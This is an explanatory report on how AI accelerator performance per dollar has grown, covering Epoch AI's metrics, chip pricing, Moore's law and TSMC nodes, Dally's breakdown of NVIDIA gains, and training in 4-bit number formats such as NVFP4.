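The measured improvement from one chip to another depends on the metric. Epoch AI compares NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, with the GB300, a Blackwell chip that began selling in 2025. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance but costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars, so it offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

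The P100 cost $5,700 at launch and could do about 19 trillion FP16 operations per second, or half as many in FP32. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the GB300's price at $38,000 to $49,000, with a midpoint of about $43,000. At its dense peak, the GB300 can do about 2,500 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 15,000 trillion in FP4. Its general-purpose units can do roughly 80 trillion in FP32.

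| Metric | P100 | GB300 | Performance gain | Gain per dollar, before inflation | Gain per dollar, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general units (trillion per second) | 9.5 | 80 | 8x | 1.1x | 1.5x |
| FP16, dense (trillion per second) | 19 | 2,500 | 132x | 17x | 24x |
| TPP | 304 | 60,000 | 197x | 26x | 36x |

The last figure differs slightly from Epoch AI's 37x because the inputs here are rounded. Over nine years, the gains in performance per dollar range from about 1% a year for FP32, without adjusting for inflation, to 49% a year for TPP, after adjusting for it. Counting TF32 as FP32 would raise the performance gain in the first row from about 8x to about 130x.

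TPP cancels out the effect of shorter numbers only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. But Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300, the version of this chip that NVIDIA sells outside the GB300 racks, is about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. The GB300's TPP is therefore about 60,000 in FP4 (15,000 × 4) but 40,000 in FP16 (2,500 × 16).

Epoch AI's ratio of 2.33 for the GB300 matches the chip's FP4 figure. A $43,000 chip needs a TPP of about 61,000 to offer 2.33 times the performance per dollar of a $26,000 H100. Using the GB300's FP16 rate would lower its ratio to about 1.55, below the GB200's 1.76, because the GB300 costs more and has the same FP16 speed. The average ratio for the last quarter of 2025 would fall from 2.32 to about 1.91, and the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

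The extra FP4 speed benefits buyers whose models run well in FP4. For buyers who still need FP8 or FP16, the lower rate is closer to what they got for their money. Huang's law, a claim of very fast GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, goes much further in mixing formats. One version compares the P100's FP16 rate to a 2024 chip's FP4 rate with sparsity.

### What buyers pay for a chip

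Large customers negotiate their prices privately, and many buy whole servers or racks. Epoch AI's evidence on what they pay varies widely, even for the H100.

Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of the H100's generation, not counting China, which comes to $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI estimated that revenue at $126 billion, which would imply about $30,000. Either number could be rounded, and some of the revenue may come from server parts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported prices of $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, while H100 servers in a small set of public listings cost about $35,000 per GPU.

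Price estimates also depend on sales estimates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a coding error that made its model use higher NVIDIA prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. After the correction, estimated H100 and H200 shipments apparently exceeded the number NVIDIA had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly. This was a reasonable way to reconcile the figures, but it means the prices are partly outputs of the model.

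Whether a price covers a card or a server can change the result more than any of these disagreements. An A100 card cost about $10,000 in 2023. NVIDIA's eight-GPU A100 server cost $199,000 at its launch in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU. In 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that an H100 cost about $24,000 by itself and $34,000 per GPU in a server. The A100's dense FP16 peak is 312 trillion operations per second, and the H100's is 989 trillion. The H100 therefore offers 1.3 times the A100's performance per dollar at card prices and 2.3 times at server prices. Part of this gap is due to timing, since the A100's card price is from late in the chip's life and its server price is from launch.

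Blackwell GPUs sold in racks are also hard to price individually. SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack of 72 GB200s costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU because part of the rack's price pays for networking and other equipment. Del Sozzo and colleagues price a B300 at $55,000, extrapolated from an eight-GPU system, and calculate that it offers 5.2 times the TPP per dollar of an H20. Epoch AI's figures imply a ratio of about seven, mainly because it uses a lower price for the GB300.

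Advertised prices are often higher still. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a price index for AI hardware lists servers with eight B300s at $399,999 to $682,000, or about $50,000 to $85,000 per GPU. New H100 servers cost $40,555 per GPU in the same index, but a bare board with eight H100s cost $179,000, or about $22,400 per GPU. Sellers may accept less than they ask, so these figures are weak evidence of what large buyers pay.

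Studies also differ in how they treat inflation. Epoch AI's sales analysis and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* both adjust for it using consumer prices. Our World in Data explains that AI goods and services have no comprehensive price index, and that consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. Del Sozzo and colleagues do not adjust for inflation, so their growth rates would be a few percentage points higher in constant dollars.

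### Why Epoch AI publishes several rates

Epoch AI's pages give different growth rates because they measure different things. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard uses the 49% rate from the sales analysis, which describes the average dollar spent between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives a doubling time for performance per dollar of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or growth of 32% a year. That is close to the 30% a year that Epoch AI reported for leading chips when it introduced its hardware database, which takes release prices from news coverage and price archives and does not weight chips by sales.

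Another Epoch AI series tracks leading data-center GPUs at server prices. It divides the price of NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX server by eight and adjusts for inflation with a producer price index. The per-GPU price is closer to the cost of a working system than a card price is, but the resulting rate isn't directly comparable with the other two.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate of 37.5% to 41% is the best of the group for long-run growth in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI developers use, because it covers 18 years and uses one format after 2016. However, it includes the jump from tensor cores. The 49% rate is more useful for describing how much more computing AI companies' recent spending bought, if the FP4 speed of the newest chips counts as performance.

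Even a single page can mix metrics. Epoch AI's overview says the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which came out six years earlier. A 2.5-year doubling time would give only a fivefold gain over that period. Comparing both chips in FP16, at the overview's prices of $34,000 for the H100 and $5,700 for the P100, gives about 8.7x. The 17x figure matches a comparison of the H100 in FP8 with the P100 in FP16, or of the H100 in FP16 with the P100 in FP32, either of which doubles the apparent gain by using a shorter format for the newer chip.

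## Moore's law and what chip manufacturing still contributes

Some of the improvement in GPUs comes from better manufacturing, which people usually discuss as Moore's law. The name covers at least four claims: the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, each transistor takes up less area, each one costs less, and smaller transistors run faster without producing more heat per square millimeter. These claims all held for decades, then failed at different times. Some writers stretch the name further; *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses it for performance per dollar itself.

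### Transistors per chip and per area

In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, which implied 65,000 by 1975. He later revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. The often-quoted doubling time of 18 months comes from memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled about every three years.

The claim about transistors per chip has held up best. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, about 3.2 million times the number Moore expected for 1975. That is one doubling every 2.3 years.

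Moore did not originally count on transistors shrinking quickly. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) points out that he thought the dimensions of 1965 were already small enough to fit 65,000 components on a quarter of a square inch. But each new process node cut the smallest feature's length by about 30%, which halves its area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). New nodes arrived every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that.

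That pace slowed in the 2010s. Intel introduced its 14-nanometer node in 2014 and then needed about five years for the next one. Even before then, the area per transistor was no longer halving with each node. By Intel's figures, it fell only 38% per node between 2002 and 2012, mainly because the wiring had become more complex. TSMC slowed down as well. In *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, Gwennap expected TSMC's 3-nanometer chips to ship three years after its 5-nanometer chips, with a smaller density gain than at earlier nodes.

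### Cost per transistor

The cost of making a transistor is the cost of processing a square millimeter of wafer multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. The processing cost per square millimeter rose with each node, but chipmakers periodically moved to larger wafers, which brought it back down. With that cost roughly flat and the area halving every three years, a transistor got about 21% cheaper a year. Moving to a new node every two years raised this to almost 30%.

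The last move to larger wafers, to a diameter of 300 millimeters, came around 2002. The industry expected 450-millimeter wafers to follow around 2012, but they never arrived. Flamm reproduces figures that Intel gave its shareholders in 2015, with every value set to 1 at the 130-nanometer node:

| Node (nm) | Year | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
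| 130 | 2002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 65 | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 32 | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

By these figures, Intel's cost per transistor fell about 17% a year for 12 years, even though processing a given area became 2.5 times as expensive. Flamm is a little suspicious of the data because the area falls by exactly the same percentage at five nodes in a row, which looks more like a fitted trend than a set of measurements.

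By contrast, companies that buy their chips from contract manufacturers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, complained publicly around 2012 that their costs were no longer falling as they used to. NVIDIA and AMD skipped the 20-nanometer node and made graphics chips at 28 nanometers for five years. A marketing director at Samsung's contract manufacturing business said that its 14-nanometer transistors cost more than the previous ones.

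Fixed costs explain some of the difference. Designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and about $270 million in 2014, according to an industry estimate that Flamm cites. Intel's figures probably leave out such costs, which add little to the cost of each chip for a company selling millions of GPUs but much more for a company with a low-volume product.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

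In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described how a transistor could get smaller, faster and less power-hungry at the same time. This is Dennard scaling. A transistor is a switch, and the power it uses is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency,

where capacitance reflects how much electric charge each switch takes. Dennard's recipe shrinks the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by 30%. Capacitance also falls 30%, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often:

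0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.48

The transistor uses about half the power on half the area, so the chip runs 40% faster and gets no hotter.

The recipe failed because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, but a small current leaks through even when the transistor is off. Running at a lower voltage without losing speed requires a lower threshold, and lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage roughly tenfold. For decades the leakage was too small to matter. By the early 2000s, chips had so many transistors with such low thresholds that leakage used a substantial part of their power, and designers stopped lowering the voltage at around one volt.

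At a constant voltage, the same 30% shrink multiplies each transistor's power by 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 0.98 while halving its area, so the heat per square millimeter doubles. Even at a constant clock speed, heat density rises by about 40% per node.

Clock speeds stalled in 2003 and 2004. Intel's desktop processors improved by about 60% a year on standard tests in the late 1990s, but by 17% to 25% a year after 2005. Chipmakers instead used the additional transistors to add processor cores, which helps only when software can split its work into parallel pieces. Matrix multiplication splits up very easily, so GPUs lost less from this change than ordinary processors. The H100 GPU runs at less than half the 4 gigahertz Intel reached.

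### TSMC's recent nodes

TSMC makes NVIDIA's leading AI chips, so its nodes matter most for accelerators. It started volume production of N2, its 2-nanometer node, in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. It planned to start production of A16, a successor aimed at AI and other large processors, in the second half of 2026.

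The densities below are estimates for the densest type of logic circuit, mostly calculated from cell dimensions. The A16 estimate is the N2 figure plus the 7% to 10% gain that TSMC claims. The wafer prices are rumors compiled in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. The last column is the wafer price divided by the number of transistors that would fit on a defect-free 300-millimeter wafer.

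| Node | Production start | Million logic transistors per mm² | SRAM cell (µm²) | Rumored wafer price | Cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | 138 | 0.021 | $16,000 | $1.64 |
| N3 | 2022 | 215 | 0.021 | $18,000–20,000 | $1.18–1.32 |
| N2 | 2025 | 236 | 0.021 | $30,000 | $1.80 |
| A16 | 2026 (planned) | 253–260 | not known | $45,000 | $2.45–2.52 |

By these estimates, logic density grew 1.7-fold between N5 and N2. At that pace, it would double in about seven years. No real chip comes close to the listed densities across its whole area. The H100, made on a version of TSMC's 5-nanometer technology, averages about 98 million transistors per square millimeter.

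Density estimates also depend on the method. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports that the research firm TechInsights puts N2 at 313 million transistors per square millimeter, while TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives the 236 million in the table. TechInsights' figure for Intel's competing 18A node is also about 30% higher, so the difference comes mostly from the counting method. Combining TechInsights' N2 density with another source's N3 density would greatly exaggerate the gain from N3 to N2.

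SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, has almost stopped shrinking. A cell holding one bit occupies 0.021 square micrometers in TSMC's N5, N3 and N2 processes. Before TSMC presented N2, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported a smaller N2 cell of 0.0175 square micrometers, but TSMC's *Memory*, a list of its research papers, gives 0.021.

TSMC still fits about 10% more SRAM into a given area at N2. In *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, LaPedus explains that the company connected more cells to each shared wire, which reduced the supporting circuitry needed around them. The published numbers are consistent with this, since at 38.1 million bits per square millimeter, the cells cover 80% of the N2 array, compared with about 68% at 7 nanometers. This kind of saving can't continue for long, because it can only come from the remaining 20%.

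Wafer prices are the least certain figures in the table, because TSMC doesn't publish them. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, writes that TechInsights estimated from TSMC's accounts that 3-nanometer wafers cost thousands of dollars less than $20,000 each in volume, and he expected N2 wafers to cost less than $30,000. At $20,000 and $30,000, he notes, buyers would pay 1.5 times as much for 1.15 times the density, or about 30% more per transistor. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relays a report of $25,000 to $27,000 for 3-nanometer wafers. At $26,000, N3 transistors would cost $1.71 per billion, and N2 transistors would cost 5% more.

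Jones's estimate for N3 is better supported because he could check it against TSMC's revenue. The A16 price is little more than rumor. Still, none of the reported prices implies that N2 transistors are much cheaper than N3 transistors, and prices are going up. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that contract manufacturers have told chip designers to expect increases of 10% to more than 20% in 2027.

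### Larger dies and more of them

A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern through a mask called a reticle, and it can expose at most 26 by 33 millimeters (858 square millimeters) at a time. The H100's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits, measures 814 square millimeters. NVIDIA could not make its next die much larger, so it put two in one package.

Blackwell's two dies exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, according to *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist (Dally, 2024). That is faster than the chip's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, and software can treat the two dies as one GPU. NVIDIA had sold boards with two GPU dies in the 2010s, such as the K80, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that a much slower link connected them.

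The faster link depends on advanced packaging, which places processor dies and memory stacks on a shared base with far finer wiring than a circuit board. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100 because it has twice as many dies, each with only 30% more transistors.

Packaging two dies together raises the number of transistors per chip but doesn't make each transistor cheaper, because two dies use twice as much wafer. NVIDIA can afford this because processor silicon is a small part of an accelerator's cost. About 60 dies of the H100's size fit on a wafer, so at $16,000 per wafer, each die costs a few hundred dollars before accounting for defects, while the H100 sells for around $30,000.

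### Dally's accounting of a thousandfold gain

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) estimates how much each kind of improvement contributed to NVIDIA's progress. In its chart, the peak speed of a single GPU for inference, which means running a trained model, rises by a factor of 1,015, from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. Dally split this gain into four factors, and a year later he updated them to include Blackwell, at 20,000 trillion. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the gain is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. In the 2023 version, improvements in the manufacturing process contributed a factor of 2.5, so their share is ln 2.5 / ln 1,000 ≈ 13%.

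| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | Share | K20X to Blackwell | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 40% | 32x | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 37% | 12.5x | 30% |
| Process | 2.5x | 13% | 3x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 10% | 2x | 8% |
| Die size | – | – | 2x | 8% |
| Product | 1,000x | 100% | 4,800x | 100% |

The products match the chart closely. A process gain of 2.5x in ten years is about 10% a year.

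The complex instructions are mostly tensor core instructions. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding any instruction uses about 30 picojoules, or 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction has the same overhead but uses about 110 picojoules for arithmetic.

Dally's factors are harder to separate than multiplying them together suggests. If halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, going from 32 bits to 8 should make it only four times as fast. Dally's factor of 16 for this change fits the circuit design better than the speeds on data sheets, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

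The factor of 2.5 for process probably understates what manufacturing contributed. The K20X performs 3.94 trillion ordinary FP32 operations per second, and the H100's general units perform 67 trillion, or 17 times as many. Tensor cores, short number formats and sparsity did not contribute to that gain, which equals 41% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Some of it came from a larger die, better design and a higher power limit, so 41% is too high for process alone. But the extra transistors probably contributed more than a factor of 2.5, and the tensor cores needed transistors too.

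### Huang's law

The thousandfold gain is now the usual evidence for Huang's law. The idea dates to a 2018 speech, quoted in *There’s a new law going on*, in which Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA's GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law. *IEEE Spectrum* then named the law after him. The two gains imply similar annual rates, 1.9x for 25-fold in five years and 2x for a thousandfold in ten. However, the 2018 figure described a scientific workload, while Dally's chart shows peak rates in progressively shorter number formats.

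Del Sozzo and his colleagues object to this mixing of precisions because a 4-bit number can't do everything a 16-bit number can, and designers can't keep halving the number of bits. They calculate that the mixing nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Dally's chart shows this effect. It lists the V100 of 2017 at 125 trillion operations per second in dense FP16, and the H100 at 4,000 trillion in FP8 with sparsity. That is a 32-fold gain in five years, or 2x a year. In dense FP16, the H100 reaches 989 trillion, a gain of only 7.9x, or 1.5x a year.

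NVIDIA argues that AI developers do run models in 8 bits, so the speed is useful to them. This is a fair answer for the past decade, but it does little to support Dally's confidence that Huang's law will continue, because smaller number formats supplied the largest share of the gain and 4-bit numbers leave little room for further reductions in precision.

### Is Moore's law over?

NVIDIA considers Moore's law mostly over. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article by Merritt on NVIDIA's blog, describes a "post-Moore's law era" in which engineers have to invent something new for each chip, while an earlier generation could rely on smaller transistors being faster. NVIDIA has an interest in this account because it sells its chip designs and buys the manufacturing from other companies. But the argument relies mainly on the end of Dennard scaling, which is beyond dispute.

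Chip manufacturers say transistors are still improving. At N2, its 2-nanometer node, TSMC switched to transistors whose gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. This gives the gate better control and reduces leakage, the problem that ended Dennard scaling. TSMC claims that N2 uses 25% to 30% less power than N3E, a version of its 3-nanometer node, at the same speed. Intel's 18A uses the same type of transistor and also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as TSMC's A16 will. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all began producing 2-nanometer-class chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

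A 30% cut in power lets a data center with a fixed electricity supply do about 43% more work, which may matter more to its owner than the price of a transistor. But manufacturers' claims need checking. Jones found that a TSMC chart showed a 55% improvement in power efficiency from N3 to N2, while the company had announced 30%. TSMC left the chart out of the final paper.

Flamm measures Moore's law by cost and finds a marked slowdown. He disputes Byrne and colleagues' estimate that prices fell 43% a year from 2008 to 2013. Flamm argues that their regression left out chip characteristics that affect both performance and production cost, which made prices seem to fall faster than they did.

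Other figures support Flamm. Intel's cost per transistor was falling only about 15% a year at the time, and its processors were getting 17% to 25% faster each year. At constant chip prices, those gains would cut the price of performance by 15% to 20% a year. A 43% decline would have required large price cuts as well, but Intel's posted prices had become unusually stable.

Flamm concluded that computing costs would fall much more slowly from then on and that software might become the main source of progress. This has largely come true for general-purpose processors, but not for AI accelerators, whose performance per dollar kept growing by 30% or more a year. Designers achieved those gains by tailoring chips to matrix arithmetic and using fewer bits for each number.

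## Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4

The shortest floating-point numbers that NVIDIA's data-center GPUs could multiply directly had 32 bits before 2016 and 4 bits by 2024. In Dally's breakdown, shorter formats account for about 40% of the gain in peak speed since 2012, more than any other source. The extra speed is only useful if models still train and run well with less precise numbers.

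### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number has three parts. One bit holds the sign, the exponent sets the scale as a power of two, and the mantissa holds the digits after a leading 1:

value = ± (1 + mantissa) × 2^exponent

The mantissa is a fraction between 0 and 1. For example, 6 is (1 + 0.5) × 2², with a mantissa of 0.5 and an exponent of 2. Extra exponent bits widen a format's range, and extra mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighboring numbers.

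| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00098 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00006 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 |
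| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.00006 | 0.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

Labels such as E4M3 give the number of exponent and mantissa bits. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, plus their negatives. BF16 is as long as FP16 but has three fewer mantissa bits and three more exponent bits, so its range matches FP32's. TF32 saves no memory because its numbers are still stored in 32 bits, and the tensor core drops 13 of those bits only before multiplying.

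### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

A multiplier multiplies every bit of one mantissa by every bit of the other and adds up the results, as in long multiplication. Counting the leading 1, FP32 needs 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, FP16 needs 121, FP8 (E4M3) needs 16 and FP4 needs 4. Going from FP32 to FP4 cuts the number of bits by a factor of 8 but the number of one-bit products by a factor of 144. The area and energy of the whole unit fall by less, because it also adds the exponents and sums the products, and tensor cores keep the final sum in FP32 even when the inputs are FP4.

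The resources needed to move data fall only in proportion to the number of bits, because each bit must be stored in memory and sent along a wire. The same wires can deliver twice as many 8-bit numbers to a tensor core as 16-bit ones. This is roughly why halving the bits usually doubles a chip's throughput, even though the multipliers shrink by much more than half.

### Block scaling

FP4's largest value is only 12 times its smallest nonzero value, while the numbers in a neural network can differ by factors of thousands. Block scaling handles this wider range by storing one shared scale factor for each small group of numbers. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support two 4-bit versions of block scaling. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares them.

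MXFP4, an open standard, gives each block of 32 numbers an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in E4M3, which allows finer steps but has a much narrower range. To compensate, NVFP4 adds one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number (4 + 8/32) and NVFP4 takes 4.5 (4 + 8/16).

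For example, suppose the largest number in a matrix is 6, and one short block contains 0.03, −0.07, 0.13, 0.17, −0.22 and 0.48. If the whole matrix shares one scale, nothing is rescaled because 6 already fits FP4's range. Five of the six numbers in the block then round to zero.

To convert the block to NVFP4, the GPU does the following:

1. It divides the block's largest number by FP4's largest value to get the ideal scale, 0.48 / 6 = 0.08.
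2. It multiplies 0.08 by a matrix-wide factor of 6 × 448 / 6 = 448, which makes full use of E4M3's range. The result is 35.84, and the nearest E4M3 number is 36. The actual scale is therefore 36 / 448 ≈ 0.0804.
3. It divides each number by 0.0804, which gives 0.37, −0.87, 1.62, 2.12, −2.74 and 5.97, and rounds these to 0.5, −1, 1.5, 2, −3 and 6.

Multiplying the rounded numbers by 0.0804 approximately recovers the originals. MXFP4 can only store scales that are powers of two, so the GPU rounds 0.0804 up to 0.125.

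| Original | Matrix scale only | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| −0.07 | 0 | −0.063 | −0.080 |
| 0.13 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.121 |
| 0.17 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.161 |
| −0.22 | 0 | −0.250 | −0.241 |
| 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| **Total error** | **0.64** | **0.11** | **0.06** |

MXFP4 does worse than NVFP4 here because its scale is too large for the block. The largest number becomes 0.48 / 0.125 = 3.84, which rounds to 4, so the block never uses the value 6.

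### Hardware support since 2016

The table shows when NVIDIA's data-center GPUs gained each format and how much faster it ran than a longer format on the same chip.

| Year | GPU | New format | Peak speed on the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | FP16 in general units | 2x FP32 |
| 2017 | V100 | FP16 in tensor cores | 8x FP32 |
| 2020 | A100 | TF32 and BF16 in tensor cores | TF32: 8x FP32; BF16: same as FP16 |
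| 2022 | H100 | FP8 | 2x FP16 |
| 2024 | B200 | FP4 and FP6 | FP4: 2x FP8; FP6: same as FP8 |
| 2025 | B300 | None | FP4: 3.1x FP8 |

Shorter numbers explain only part of the largest speedups. Epoch AI found that the H100 is about 30 times as fast in INT8, an 8-bit integer format, as in FP32 on its general-purpose units. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 4, and the rest comes from the tensor cores and other design changes that favor shorter formats.

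The B300 breaks the halving rule, because NVIDIA's specifications list 14,000 trillion operations per second in FP4, more than three times the 4,500 trillion in FP8. The extra speed fits the arithmetic above, since an FP4 multiplier is much less than half the size of an FP8 one, and a designer who can supply the data has room for more than twice as many. NVIDIA also cut back the B300's FP64 hardware, which probably freed some space. FP6 breaks the rule in the other direction. It runs no faster than FP8, so its only advantage is that it uses less memory.

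### Evidence from training

Researchers judge a shorter format mainly by its effect on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. FP16, the first step down from FP32, was common by the late 2010s. In 2017, researchers at NVIDIA and Baidu showed that models could train with FP16 multiplications if the main copy of the weights stayed in FP32. The weights needed the longer format because training changes them by tiny amounts, and in FP16, adding 0.0001 to 1 still gives 1. The researchers also multiplied the loss by a constant so that small gradients, which determine how each weight changes, would not round to zero.

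The best-known demonstration of FP8 training is DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8. In trial runs on smaller models, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. NVIDIA's FP8 training uses a similar method, with one scale for each block of 128 by 128 weights.

NVIDIA then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58% for NVFP4 and 62.62% for FP8), but the NVFP4 model scored lower on coding (56.67% compared with 59.52%). NVIDIA suspected that noise in the coding tests might explain the gap.

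Getting this close took several additional techniques:

- **Stochastic rounding** of gradients makes the rounding errors average out. A value of 0.3 rounds to 0.5 with a probability of 60% and to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.3.
- **Random Hadamard transforms** spread unusually large values over their neighbors. The simplest version turns the pair (8, 0) into (5.7, 5.7), which is easier to store with one shared scale.
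- **Two-dimensional scaling** gives each block of 16 by 16 weights the same scale. Training reads the weights by row in one direction and by column in the other, and separate scales would produce two different versions of each weight.

NVIDIA also kept 16% of the linear layers, which do most of the matrix multiplication, in BF16. When it put every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. The attention calculations, the embeddings and the output layer also stayed in BF16 or FP32. "4-bit training" therefore means training in which most of the large multiplications use 4-bit inputs.

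The largest test so far is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, again keeping the last 15% of the network and several other kinds of layers in higher precision. A full BF16 run for comparison would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA instead switched copies of the model to BF16 at three points and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss was less than 0.4% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16. This is weaker evidence than two separate runs, because any lasting damage from the earlier 4-bit training would affect both versions.

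Training diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at around 8 trillion tokens, to adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, and fixed it by going back to FP32. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause, although the model had trained in it until then. NVIDIA got past the problem by returning to an earlier checkpoint, lowering the learning rate sooner and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens.

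In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared NVFP4 with BF16 on smaller models. They combined the best available techniques and trained two models on a trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15% of each network in BF16. The final loss was just under 1.2% above BF16 for the 8-billion-parameter model and just under 0.81% above it for the 30-billion-parameter one. With every layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. The methods' rankings did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Short tests of 4-bit training, which make up much of the literature, are therefore poor evidence about full-length runs.

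Two other results support keeping some layers in higher precision. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), the loss gap rose from 0.59% to 0.91% when the last four layers were not kept in higher precision. Removing stochastic rounding, Hadamard transforms or two-dimensional scaling alone raised it less. In a test for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVFP4 training produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 because the format rounded very small values to zero. The number returned to normal when NVIDIA switched the model back to BF16.

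*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a counterexample, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, including in its first and last layers, before a final stage in BF16. The model's design keeps many of its internal values at a fixed overall size, which may explain why it tolerated FP4 better.

Training Dory in NVFP4 was only about 20% faster overall than in BF16, although Blackwell's tensor cores are at least four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16. If the 4-bit multiplications had run four times as fast as the BF16 ones they replaced, a 20% speedup would mean that the replaced multiplications had taken only about 22% of the BF16 training time (1 / (0.78 + 0.22/4) ≈ 1.2). More likely, they had taken a larger share, and the 4-bit multiplications ran well below their peak speed.

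Even a small increase in loss can cancel a speedup of this size. When NVIDIA compared MXFP4 with NVFP4 on an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4's loss was about one percentage point worse, and it needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's. At that rate, a loss gap of only about 0.6 points would cancel a 20% speedup. The rate surely varies between models, but most of the gaps above are large enough for this effect to matter. Nemotron 3 Ultra's gap of less than 0.4% is the most encouraging.

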